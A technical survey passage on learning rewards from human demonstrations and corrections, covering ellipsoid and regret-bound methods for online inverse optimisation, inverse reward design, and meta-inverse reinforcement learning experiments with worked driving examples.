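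Suppose the true $\theta(s)$ is $-0.3$ and the learner knows only that it lies between $-1$ and 1. The learner first offers 0, and the human leaves, so $\theta(s)$ is at most 0. It then offers 0.5, and the human stays, so $\theta(s)$ is at least $-0.5$. The human leaves for 0.25 and stays for 0.375, which places $\theta(s)$ between $-0.375$ and $-0.25$. The midpoint of this interval is within 0.0625 of the true value, so four tasks are enough for an accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In general, the number of tasks needed is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This number does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration includes the human's choice in every state.

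Without payments, Amin and Singh had to compare the states with one another. In each experiment, their learner pairs up the remaining candidates for the best state and lets the human choose one from each pair, which halves the number of candidates. It finds the worst state in the same way. For any other state, the human chooses between staying there permanently and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If the human is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. For $d$ states, the procedure takes on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ experiments.

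Amin and Singh consider such complete control over the environment unrealistic, and also study a learner restricted to a given set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls.

### When the tasks are imposed

In the other setting, the learner does not choose the tasks, which may arrive in the least helpful order. It proposes a policy for each one. The human accepts the policy if its value under the human's own reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Otherwise the proposal counts as a mistake, and the human demonstrates an optimal policy.

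Let $\theta$ and $R$ now be weights on $d$ features, with each weight in $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. With a separate reward for each state, $d$ is the number of states minus one. A policy's feature expectations form a vector $x$, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1. Amin and colleagues adapt the ellipsoid method from linear programming. The learner keeps an ellipsoid containing every $\theta$ not yet ruled out, and proposes the policy that would be optimal if its centre $c$ were the true $\theta$.

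Suppose that the proposal $x_t$ is a mistake and the human demonstrates $x_t^*$. Then

$$(\theta+R_t)\cdot(x_t^*-x_t)>\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad (c+R_t)\cdot(x_t^*-x_t)\le 0.$$

The first inequality holds because the proposal loses more than $\varepsilon$ under the true reward, the second because the proposal was optimal for the centre. Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward:

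$$(\theta-c)\cdot(x_t^*-x_t)>\varepsilon.$$

The true $\theta$ thus lies on a known side of a plane through the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the other half and encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. By a standard result, the new ellipsoid's volume is at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the old volume.

This can't go on forever, because the region around the true $\theta$ always survives. Any discarded $\theta'$ satisfies $(\theta'-c)\cdot(x_t^*-x_t)<0$, so $(\theta-\theta')\cdot(x_t^*-x_t)>\varepsilon$. The entries of $x_t^*-x_t$ add up to at most 2 in absolute value, so at least one weight in $\theta'$ must be more than $\varepsilon/2$ away from the true one. Even if $\theta$ sits in a corner of the initial cube of possibilities, a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$ survives every cut. The first ellipsoid is the ball of radius $\sqrt d$ around the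 cube. Comparing the two volumes limits the number of mistakes $M$:

$$M\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $d=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this allows at most 101 mistakes, compared with four tasks when the learner can choose them. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss that the human tolerates, while in the four-task case it is the accuracy of each weight.) Some of the difference arises because the proof uses a loose bound. In three dimensions each new ellipsoid has exactly 27/32 of the old volume, and using this ratio lowers the limit to 74.

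Another part of the difference is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues construct a sequence of tasks that each test a single weight, with rewards set so that the learner's best guess is little better than chance. Each answer roughly halves the uncertainty about one weight, so any learner makes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. A learner that chooses the tasks can get information about all $d$ weights from the same demonstration, which is why $d$ doesn't appear in its bound. The lower bound is weak for small problems. With $d=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the construction guarantees only 1.5 mistakes on average. Belogolovsky and colleagues later applied the ellipsoid method to the matrix that links contexts to rewards.

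### Why few mistakes do not identify θ

The motorway example has one unknown, $b$, so the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose it runs from 0 to 6 and the true value is 1. The learner acts on the centre, $b=3$. In light traffic it overtakes, as the driver would, so the driver accepts the proposal and the interval doesn't change, however often this task comes up. The first time the traffic is heavy, the learner stays behind the lorry and loses 3. The driver then demonstrates overtaking, which cuts the interval to between 0 and 3 and moves its centre to 1.5. From then on, the learner makes no mistakes in light or heavy traffic, though $b$ could still be anything from 0 to 3.

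The example also shows that the algorithm wastes information. A driver who overtakes in heavy traffic must have a $b$ of at most 2, but the algorithm always cuts the interval at its centre, so the interval still includes values up to 3.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing or size. The last mistake may come after a million tasks without one, and a loss just above $\varepsilon$ counts the same as a disastrous one. A long run without mistakes is therefore reassuring only if the tasks were varied enough to expose errors. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, every weight at the centre is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. But the learner cannot check this condition while others choose the tasks.

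They also consider an intermediate case, in which the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only $R$. The learner sets $R=-c$, so that all policies look equally good to it. Any remaining difference between $\theta$ and $c$ then makes some policies better than others in the human's eyes, and the human objects if the learner picks a bad one. Whether this works depends on how much the available policies differ. Subtract the average feature expectations from those of each policy, and arrange the results as the columns of a matrix with $d$ rows. The "spread" is the $d$-th largest singular value of this matrix, which measures how much the policies vary in the direction where they vary least. If the learner can try $K$ policies, after on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ suitable tasks every weight is accurate to within

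$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}}.$$

(The proof assumes that the learner, when all policies look equal, happens to pick the worst one.)

Suppose the weights on "fast" and "close" are both unknown. The three policies available in light traffic have a spread of about 1.4, so a tolerance of 0.1 in value determines both weights to within about 0.07. If the driver could only stay behind or overtake, the spread would be zero. The driver's choices would then depend only on eight times the weight on "fast" plus twice the weight on "close", so no task reward could separate the two weights.

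### What the human has to do

The ellipsoid method requires the human to notice when a policy loses more than $\varepsilon$. Amin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the human only has to say yes or no, and because a fault the human doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. The second argument is less convincing in the medical or driving examples, where a patient can be harmed by an error the supervising doctor overlooks. The learner will also repeat an overlooked error, because it receives no demonstration to correct it.

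The demonstration is supposed to be optimal, but the proof requires only that the demonstrated policy beat the proposal by more than $\varepsilon$. A driver can therefore correct the learner with an imperfect policy without doing harm, as long as it is better by that margin. A correction that is worse than the proposal can rule out the true value. For example, when the interval runs from 0 to 3, the learner overtakes in heavy traffic, which is right for the true value $b=1$. If a tired driver objects and demonstrates staying behind, the cut removes everything below 1.5, including the true value. The ellipsoid never expands to include it again, so the guarantee no longer holds.

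It is also unrealistic to expect a human to provide a complete policy, since they would normally demonstrate one drive. In the version with trajectories, a good policy can have an unlucky drive, so the human judges single actions and objects when one is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best available. The demonstration must start in the state where this happened, because a new drive from the usual starting point might never reach it. One drive is still a noisy sample of the human's policy, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before each cut. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of mistakes is of order $(d^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(d/(\delta\varepsilon))$, apart from a smaller logarithmic factor. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the new factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 100.

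### Adding up losses instead of counting mistakes

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) studies a learner that sees the expert's choice after every task but is not told how good its own choice was. A junior doctor gets similar feedback when a senior doctor says what she would have done without judging how bad the junior's decision was. In each task, the expert picks the best option from a set with known features, according to fixed, unknown weights. For example, the options can be policies, with their feature expectations as the features. The paper also replaces the count of mistakes with regret, the total loss over $T$ tasks, which includes losses too small for anyone to notice.

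They first asked how well a learner can do in a new task, given a fixed set of past choices. Those choices confine the weights to a range of directions. Consider the narrowest round cone that contains this range, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between its axis and its side. To limit its worst possible loss, the learner should act as if the weights pointed along the axis. Its loss in any new task is then at most $\sin\alpha$, where 1 is the largest possible loss. If $\alpha$ exceeds 90 degrees, no guarantee better than 1 is possible.

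In the motorway example, overtaking in light traffic shows that $b$ is between 2/3 and 4. The directions $(1,-b)$ span about 42 degrees, so $\alpha$ is about 21 degrees. The axis corresponds to $b\approx 1.4$, and the worst loss is 0.36. If the driver also stays behind the lorry in heavy traffic, $b$ is between 2 and 4 and the worst loss falls to 0.11. These limits on the value gap hold even for tasks that nobody has demonstrated, and the learner can compute them from the demonstrations alone.

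Following this rule task after task can fail. Besbes and colleagues construct sequences in which the learner suffers a substantial loss every time yet learns almost nothing about the weights, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. They fix this by replacing the exact range of directions with a simpler cone with an elliptical cross-section, and leaving the cone unchanged when the decision was nearly optimal. On each task, the learner then either loses little or learns something about the weights. Its regret grows only as $d^4\log T$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for earlier methods.

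Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, consider a similar problem, in which a map service recommends a route and then sees which one the user takes. They explain that the ellipsoid method's guarantee does not carry over because the method finds a plane close to the true weights after a limited number of cuts, but later planes may not be close. Without a verdict, the learner can't restrict its cuts to serious mistakes, and a cut after a trivial mistake may pass right next to the true weights. No ball around them is then sure to survive, so the comparison of volumes no longer works. Gollapudi and colleagues instead enlarge the region of remaining possibilities by $1/T$ in every direction and act on its centre of gravity, which gives a regret of order $d\log T$. A variant has a regret bound that does not depend on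 $T$, but is exponential in $d\log d$.

*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) addresses the computing time of these methods, which must track a region with more and more sides. Its algorithm achieves a regret of order $d\log T$ without slowing down as tasks accumulate. The paper also gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt d$, which follows from an example where each of the first $d$ tasks depends on a different weight of size $1/\sqrt d$ and random sign. In each task, the options are one unit of the feature or minus one unit. A learner guesses wrong half the time and loses $2/\sqrt d$ per wrong guess, for an average total of $\sqrt d$.

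### The bounds of 2026

Between August and October 2026, four papers settled how the total loss depends on $d$. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, covers the possible rewards with a finite list of candidates for each level of accuracy. Each candidate accepts the options it rates as nearly optimal, and the learner picks the option with the most votes, counted by weight. After seeing the expert's choice, the algorithm deletes the candidates that reject it and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's choice. The total weight never rises, because the learner's option had at least as many votes as the expert's. At each level, some candidate close to the truth is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the learner's loss is large for that level. Since its weight cannot exceed the total, this can happen only a limited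 number of times.

The regret is at most of order $d$, for any number of tasks. The same argument limits the number of losses above $\varepsilon$ to the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which matches the order of Amin and colleagues' lower bound. With three weights, at most 19 losses can exceed one eighth of the largest possible loss. The expert no longer has to judge the learner's proposals, but she must show her choice every time. The drawback is that the number of candidates is of order $T$ to a power proportional to $d$.

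*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves the same order of regret with little computation. The learner keeps a single estimate $\hat w$ of the weights and picks the best option under it. After a task, it moves the estimate in the direction $x_t^*-x_t$, from its own choice towards the expert's, with longer steps in directions it has explored less. The analysis starts with the same subtraction as the ellipsoid proof. The expert's choice is at least as good as the learner's under the true weights, and the learner's is at least as good as the expert's under $\hat w$, so the true weights minus $\hat w$ have a nonnegative inner product with $x_t^*-x_t$.

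*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) was the first paper to match the lower bound up to a constant factor, with an average regret of at most $2^{21}\sqrt d$. For $d=3$ this is about 3.6 million. Since no single loss can exceed 2, any algorithm satisfies the bound for the first 1.8 million tasks. Nobody has shown that the paper's algorithm runs in reasonable time.

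Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, solved both problems in October. Their learner resembles that of Cai and colleagues, which permanently shortens its steps in every direction it has explored. The new learner instead undoes each shortening once its estimate has moved far enough from where the shortening was made, so it can take larger steps without getting stuck. The total loss stays below $13\sqrt d$, or about 22.5 for $d=3$. Automated systems built on Google's Gemini models found the proofs in both papers, and the researchers then checked them.

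| Learner | What the human supplies | Guarantee (order of magnitude) | Computation per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search (Amin and colleagues) | Optimal behaviour in tasks that the learner chooses | Weights within $\varepsilon$ after $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ tasks | Trivial |
| Ellipsoid (Amin and colleagues) | A verdict each time, a demonstration after each mistake | $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes | One plan and one cut |
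| Besbes and colleagues | The optimal choice each time | Total loss $d^4\log T$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | The optimal choice each time | Total loss $d\log T$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ |
| Dewasurendra | The optimal choice each time | Total loss $d$ | Exponential in $d$ |
| Cai and colleagues | A choice at least as good as the learner's | Total loss $d$ | One plan and $d^2$ operations |
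| Sakaue | The optimal choice each time | Average total loss $\sqrt d$ | No polynomial bound known |
| Gupta and colleagues | A choice at least as good as the learner's | Total loss $\sqrt d$ | One plan and, in a faster variant, $d^2\log T$ operations on average |

None of these later papers has a separate task reward, but one can be added. If the learner plans for $\hat w+R$ and the human for $\theta+R$, $R$ cancels in the subtraction, as in the ellipsoid proof. The bounds of Cai and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues therefore apply to an unknown purpose combined with known task rewards, where each option is a policy. The human would still have to reveal the feature expectations of a whole policy, and a single trajectory gives only an estimate of them.

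These methods also tolerate errors that would make the ellipsoid method fail. Gupta and colleagues report that if the human's corrections sometimes point the wrong way, the regret rises by an amount proportional to the total size of these errors. Their learner never rules out any weights, so later corrections can repair the estimate. Dewasurendra also has a version in which an expert's suboptimal choices add at most a constant multiple of their total loss to the regret. This extra term grows without limit if the expert errs in every task.

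A limit on the total loss also doesn't limit the number of errors, because endless losses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to a finite amount. Sakaue therefore doesn't claim that suboptimal recommendations ever stop. A lower total doesn't always mean fewer serious mistakes either. If each weight can lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1, Gupta and colleagues' bound for $d=3$ becomes a total loss of about 38, which allows 382 losses above 0.1. The ellipsoid method, with its verdicts, allows 101. As Cai and colleagues point out, a learner can also recommend almost as well as the expert without ever identifying the weights.

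### A written reward as evidence of intent

All these learners discover a gap in their knowledge by making a mistake. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to recognise the gap beforehand, using the reward a designer has written down. Amin and colleagues take a written task reward literally and look for what it leaves out, whereas inverse reward design treats the written reward only as evidence about the true one. The designer chose weights that led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind.

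Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $\tilde M$ the environment the designer considered, and $\tilde\mu$ the feature expectations of a policy that is optimal for $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. If the true weights are $w$, the model assumes that the designer writes $\tilde w$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\mu),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true weights. In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. The robot later encounters lava. The written reward gives lava no penalty, but since there was none in the designer's environment, this omission is no evidence that lava is harmless. A robot that plans for the worst among the plausible rewards goes around it.

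Suppose that a designer tests a reward for the motorway only in light traffic and writes $b=1$. Any value between 2/3 and 4 would have made the car overtake, so the learner infers the same thing from a written 1 as from a written 3. In heavy traffic, values above 2 remain plausible, and a cautious learner stays behind the lorry. This avoids a loss of 3 if the true $b$ is 3, but causes a loss of 3 if the true $b$ is 1. The outcome depends on the prior and the degree of caution as well as on the evidence. The inference also requires knowing which environments the designer considered, and designers rarely write that down.

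## Inferring a new goal from a few demonstrations

Inverse reward design and most of the earlier methods start from a list of features, such as grass, dirt and lava. A robot that sees only camera images has no such list. A neural network can map the images directly to rewards, but it is flexible enough to fit a handful of demonstrations in countless ways. Between 2018 and 2019, several groups tried to narrow down the possible rewards using demonstrations of many other tasks. They wanted to infer goals that no training task had, such as a new spot to which a robot arm should push a mug, whereas clustering methods can only match demonstrations to goals already found. The groups' approach is called meta-learning, which means learning from many tasks how to learn a new one from little data.

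### Separating a reward from its environment

Several of these methods build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a single-task method from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). Most earlier methods plan from known transition probabilities every time they adjust the reward. The adversarial method trains a reward and a policy together, so it needs only a simulator.

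A classifier called the discriminator receives state-action pairs from the demonstrator and from the learner's current policy $\pi$, and estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. It has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a|s)},$$

where $f$ is a neural network. The learner then improves its policy using $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. This expression equals $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$, so the learner has the same objective as an entropy-regularised demonstrator with reward $f$ and $\lambda=1$. The two steps alternate until the discriminator can no longer tell the sources apart.

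At that point $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, so $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. For the driver who pulled out 73% of the time because pulling out was worth 6 and staying put 5, the learned $f$ is $-0.31$ for pulling out and $-1.31$ for staying put. The difference of 1 is correct, but it includes everything that followed from pulling out in that traffic. If the traffic changes, $f$ is still 1 higher for pulling out.

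Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From $S$, action $a$ leads to $A$ and action $b$ leads to $B$, and both $A$ and $B$ lead back to $S$. The true reward is $+1$ in $A$ and $-1$ in $B$. Potential shaping can move these rewards one step earlier, so that the agent receives $+1$ for choosing $a$ and $-1$ for choosing $b$. Both rewards give the same best policy until someone swaps the destinations of the two actions. An agent with the shaped reward then keeps choosing $a$ and ends up in $B$ every time.

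To avoid this, they split $f$ into two networks,

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $g$ is the reward to keep and $h$ absorbs the shaping. In a deterministic environment whose true reward $r$ depends only on the state, the advantage of an action over the demonstrator's average behaviour is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, with $V$ the value of each state. This has the same form as $f$, which suggests that $g$ will match $r$ and $h$ will match $V$. Fu and colleagues prove that they do, up to a constant, if the training reaches its optimum and the environment is "decomposable".

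Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if chains of such links connect all its states. A grid coloured like a chessboard is not decomposable if the agent has to move to a neighbouring cell at every step. Each move changes the cell's colour, so no chain connects black cells to white ones, and $g$ may be off by one constant on black cells and another on white ones. This error is harmless on the grid, because the colours alternate whatever the agent does, but it could mislead an agent that can stand still.

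Restricting the reward to states can also worsen imitation. In a benchmark where a simulated two-legged "cheetah" runs, it reduced the imitation score from 1,840 to 892, while the demonstrator scored 1,811. A reward that depends only on the state cannot penalise effort, for instance, unless the state includes a measure of it.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In small random environments with 16 states, a reward that depended only on the state still produced an optimal policy under new transition probabilities, while a reward that also depended on the action produced one barely better than acting at random. In a maze, they moved the gap in a wall to the other side, and only the state-only reward led the new policy to the goal consistently. They also disabled and shrank two legs of a four-legged robot,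 the "ant". A policy copied from the intact robot scored $-58.8$. A policy trained on the inferred reward turned to face forwards and crawled, scoring 130.3, less than half the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward.

### Keeping each task's reward near the average

Fu and colleagues changed the environment and kept the goal. When the goal changes too, the learner needs some link between the old goals and the new one. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that most tasks have rewards close to the average. They give each task $i$ its own weights $\theta_i$ and maximise

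$$\sum_j\log P(\tau_i^{(j)}|\theta_i)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $\tau_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th demonstration of the task, $\bar\theta$ is the average of all the tasks' current weights and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update is that of the ordinary softmax method plus a pull towards the average. The penalty amounts to a prior in which the weights are normally distributed around a common mean. This makes the method a cheaper relative of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's hierarchical model. For a new task, the algorithm fits a new set of weights, while the demonstrations of the other tasks hold the average in place.

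The main experiment used a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, in which a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. Demonstrator A liked silver and was indifferent to gold, B liked gold and was indifferent to silver, and A+B liked both. The learner could not see what each cell contained and had to learn a separate reward for every cell. It received 1,000 trajectories from two of the demonstrators and between 1 and 100 from the third.

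With two trajectories from the third demonstrator, the method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and one trajectory was enough in the best run. Learning from the third demonstrator alone took at least 50 trajectories in the best run, and several runs still had negative total rewards after 100. Pooling everyone's trajectories worked for a demonstrator who likes both metals (A+B), because a policy that is optimal for A or B is nearly optimal for A+B. However, pooling never earned a positive total reward for A or B.

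The strength of the penalty, $\kappa$, mattered when trajectories were scarce. Results varied widely from run to run at $\kappa=0.01$, which uses little information from the other tasks, and at $\kappa=1$, which Gleave and Habryka suspect uses too much. With 20 trajectories, every value they tried gave near-optimal results.

### A starting point for gradient steps

A penalty on the distance between weights makes less sense for a neural network, because a small change in one weight may alter the reward a great deal while a large change in another has no effect. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for initial weights $\theta$ from which a few gradient steps lead to a good reward for any of the tasks. Their objective is

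$$\min_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the negative log-probability of demonstrations of task $i$ under the softmax model, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The algorithm divides each training task's demonstrations into two groups. It adjusts the reward to one group, checks how well the adjusted reward predicts the other group, and shifts the starting point $\theta$ to improve that prediction. This requires calculating how the adjustment depends on $\theta$, and therefore how the optimal policy changes with the reward. The method therefore needs a known environment with a finite number of states.

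At test time, the learner updates all the network's weights by taking gradient steps on a few demonstrations of the new task. Xu and colleagues trained with as few as one step but found that taking up to 20 at test time improved the results. Stopping early keeps the reward near its starting point, much as Gleave and Habryka's penalty does. The two methods are equivalent for simple linear models, but Xu and colleagues call the comparison a coarse approximation for deep networks.

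Xu and colleagues built 1,000 training tasks from video-game images. In each task, three objects sit on a landscape of grass and dirt, and the agent has to reach one of them, avoid the other two and preferably walk on dirt. The learner saw demonstrations in one arrangement of the objects and had to act in another, so it could not succeed by memorising a route. With fewer than ten demonstrations, their method had a much smaller value gap than the alternatives. A network trained from scratch on the new task caught up only with 20 or more demonstrations.

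In a second experiment, the agent had a first-person view and moved through simulated houses. Each task was either to navigate to an object or room, or to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. Training used 1,004 tasks, and each test task came with five demonstrations. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | Carry, known houses | Navigate, known houses | Carry, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
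|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Reward learned from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Reward pretrained on all tasks, then adjusted | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Meta-learned starting point, not adjusted | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| Meta-learned starting point, adjusted | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

Ordinary pretraining, which looks for one reward that suits all the training tasks, did worse than no pretraining at all. The meta-learned reward is nearly useless before the adjustment but adapts well. Its advantage is about ten percentage points on the carrying tasks and small on the navigation tasks, where learning from scratch already succeeds almost 90% of the time. (Xu and colleagues also report overall success rates of 77.3% and 82.6% for their method, but the proportions of tasks implied by the other rows would give about 72% and 80%.)

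Gleave and Habryka tried a similar approach without assuming a known environment. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a task, runs several steps of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on it, and moves the initial parameters part of the way towards the result. They tested it on a car in a valley with a flag on each side, where reaching one flag earns 100 points and reaching the other loses 100. When the good flag was always on the same side, both this method and the single-task version found near-optimal solutions. When the sides varied between episodes and only the flag's colour identified the good one, the single-task version could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 trajectories, so the meta-learner had no working single-task method to extend. They suspect that adversarial training settles on one of the two routes and ignores the other.

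### Inferring a hidden goal

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removes the need to sort demonstrations by task. The method represents the goal as a short list of numbers $m$ that the learner never observes. One network, $q(m|\tau)$, infers $m$ from a trajectory $\tau$. A second network gives the reward $f(s,a,m)$, and a third gives the policy $\pi(a|s,m)$.

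Simply adding $m$ to the adversarial method is not enough, because the reward network could ignore it and learn one compromise reward for all the goals. Yu and colleagues therefore also maximise the mutual information between $m$ and the trajectories, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about $m$. Their objective is

$$\max_{f,q}\ -\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau|m)\,\|\,p_f(\tau|m)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\tau\sim p_f}\big[\log q(m|\tau)\big].$$

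The KL term, which measures the difference between two distributions, is zero when the behaviour that the reward produces for each $m$ matches the demonstrations with that goal. The other term is largest when $q$ correctly recovers $m$ from this behaviour. In each training round, the algorithm infers $m$ from a demonstration, runs the policy with this $m$, and trains $q$ to recover it from the new trajectory. It then updates the discriminator and the policy as Fu and colleagues do, including the split between a state reward and a shaping term.

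At test time, the networks' weights stay fixed. The learner infers $m$ from a single demonstration and can act immediately with the policy for that $m$. If the environment has changed, it can train a new policy on the inferred reward instead.

Yu and colleagues compared both options with methods that learn only a policy. In three of their four simulated domains they used 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with different goal positions. When the environment stayed the same, inferring a reward brought little benefit. In the maze, their policy scored $-7.37$, compared with $-6.68$ for a policy that imitates the demonstration directly. The results changed when they moved the barrier in the maze or disabled two of the ant's legs:

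| Method | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation with an inferred goal | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Yu and colleagues' policy, used directly | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy, trained on one reward for all goals | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy, trained on Yu and colleagues' reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Demonstrator | −5.37 | 331.17 |

All the copied policies still headed for where the gap had been. The maze is the stronger test because the goal position and the barrier were both new. The ant had two possible goals, forwards and backwards, so the demonstration only had to show which one applied.

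In a separate test, leaving out the mutual information lowered the maze score from $-14.13$ to $-39.24$. In the same test, using one number for $m$ worked better than using three, the true number of dimensions, so $m$ need not correspond to the coordinates of the goal. Although the learner needed only one demonstration, it still needed 5.4 million simulated steps after seeing it to train a policy for the altered maze, compared with 4 million using the true reward.

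### Policies conditioned on demonstrations

Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, in *SMILe*, also use adversarial training but do not try to recover a reward. Their networks encode a set of demonstrations $\mathcal D$ as a list of numbers, which they call a context, and the policy receives this list along with the state. (In a contextual Markov decision process, by contrast, the context is part of the task.) The objective is

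$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a|\mathcal D)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a|\mathcal D)\big)\big],$$

where $\rho$ gives the frequency of each state-action pair under the learner's or the demonstrator's policy. The discriminator supplies a temporary reward during training, but it becomes uninformative once the frequencies match. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that "imitation learning" would be a more accurate name for such methods. At test time nothing is trained, because the learner just encodes the new demonstrations and runs the policy.

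Matching the frequency of states as well as actions addresses a weakness of behavioural cloning. A cloned policy learns what to do in states the demonstrator visited. A small mistake takes it to an unfamiliar state, where it makes larger ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested both methods on the simulated cheetah, which had to run at a target speed inferred from one to four demonstrations. The training speeds ranged from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. With four sparsely sampled trajectories per training task, their method missed the target speed by 0.18 on average and behavioural cloning by 0.93. With 64 complete trajectories, the errors were 0.12 and 0.34. A cloning method that could query the demonstrator for the right action in any state it reached had the lowest error, 0.08.

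The same method works almost as well when the demonstrations show states without actions. This is useful for learning from video, for instance, but the method still doesn't infer a reward that could be used to adapt the policy when the environment changes.

| Method | Recovers | What changes for a new task | Needs a known, finite environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty towards the average | A reward | The task's own weights | Yes |
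| Meta-learned starting point | A reward | All weights of the reward network, in a few steps | Yes |
| Hidden goal | A reward and a policy | The inferred $m$ | No |
| Encoded demonstrations | A policy | The encoding | No |

### A reward that can train a new agent

A learned reward may produce a good policy during adversarial training and still be useless for training a new policy afterwards. Gleave and Habryka noticed that new policies trained on such a reward usually failed, even when the policy trained alongside it did well. Fu and colleagues explain that the discriminator only has to work on the current policy and can "forget" what it learned from earlier ones. A new policy starts by making the kind of mistakes that the final reward no longer penalises. Fu and colleagues reduce the problem by also training the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

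Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, made this the main question and found that a variety of tasks helps. Like Amin and colleagues, they add an unknown shared reward to a known task reward $\bar r_t$, such as one for closing a drawer. They call the shared part "common sense", which might include handling objects gently, and a neural network $f$ learns it from demonstrations alone. Each task has its own policy $\pi_t$ and a discriminator of the form

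$$D_t=\frac{\exp(f+\bar r_t)}{\exp(f+\bar r_t)+\pi_t(a|s)}.$$

Because $f$ is the same in every task, it can't use clues that distinguish the demonstrator from the learner in only one of them.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm and two artificial common-sense rules: move the gripper at a speed of 0.8 and keep the overall size of the action near 3. With 60,000 demonstrations of a single task, the policy trained alongside the reward behaved as intended, but a new policy trained on the final reward did not, even on the same task with the same target. The correlation between the inferred and true speed rewards was 0.18.

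Training on five targets within one task, such as five positions of a drawer, produced a reward that worked for new targets in that task. New agents moved at 82 to 93% of the desired speed there, but at only 20 to 50% on other tasks. When Glazer and colleagues trained on six different tasks with five targets each, the reward transferred to a task outside the training set, and its correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88. The new agent's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.32 for an agent with only the task reward, and it still completed the task 98.9% of the time. For action size, the average was 2.75, compared with 1.57 without the common-sense reward.

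The new task required no demonstrations because its known reward already specified the goal. When a competing method had to learn the entire reward for each task, its success rate dropped to 63–68%, even though it received demonstrations of the test task. Fu and colleagues' restriction to states would also have ruled out the action-size reward, so varied tasks can sometimes replace that restriction. But both kinds of common sense were single numbers with the same target everywhere. Handling objects gently depends on which object the robot is holding, and people know without being told that a wine glass needs more care than a hammer.

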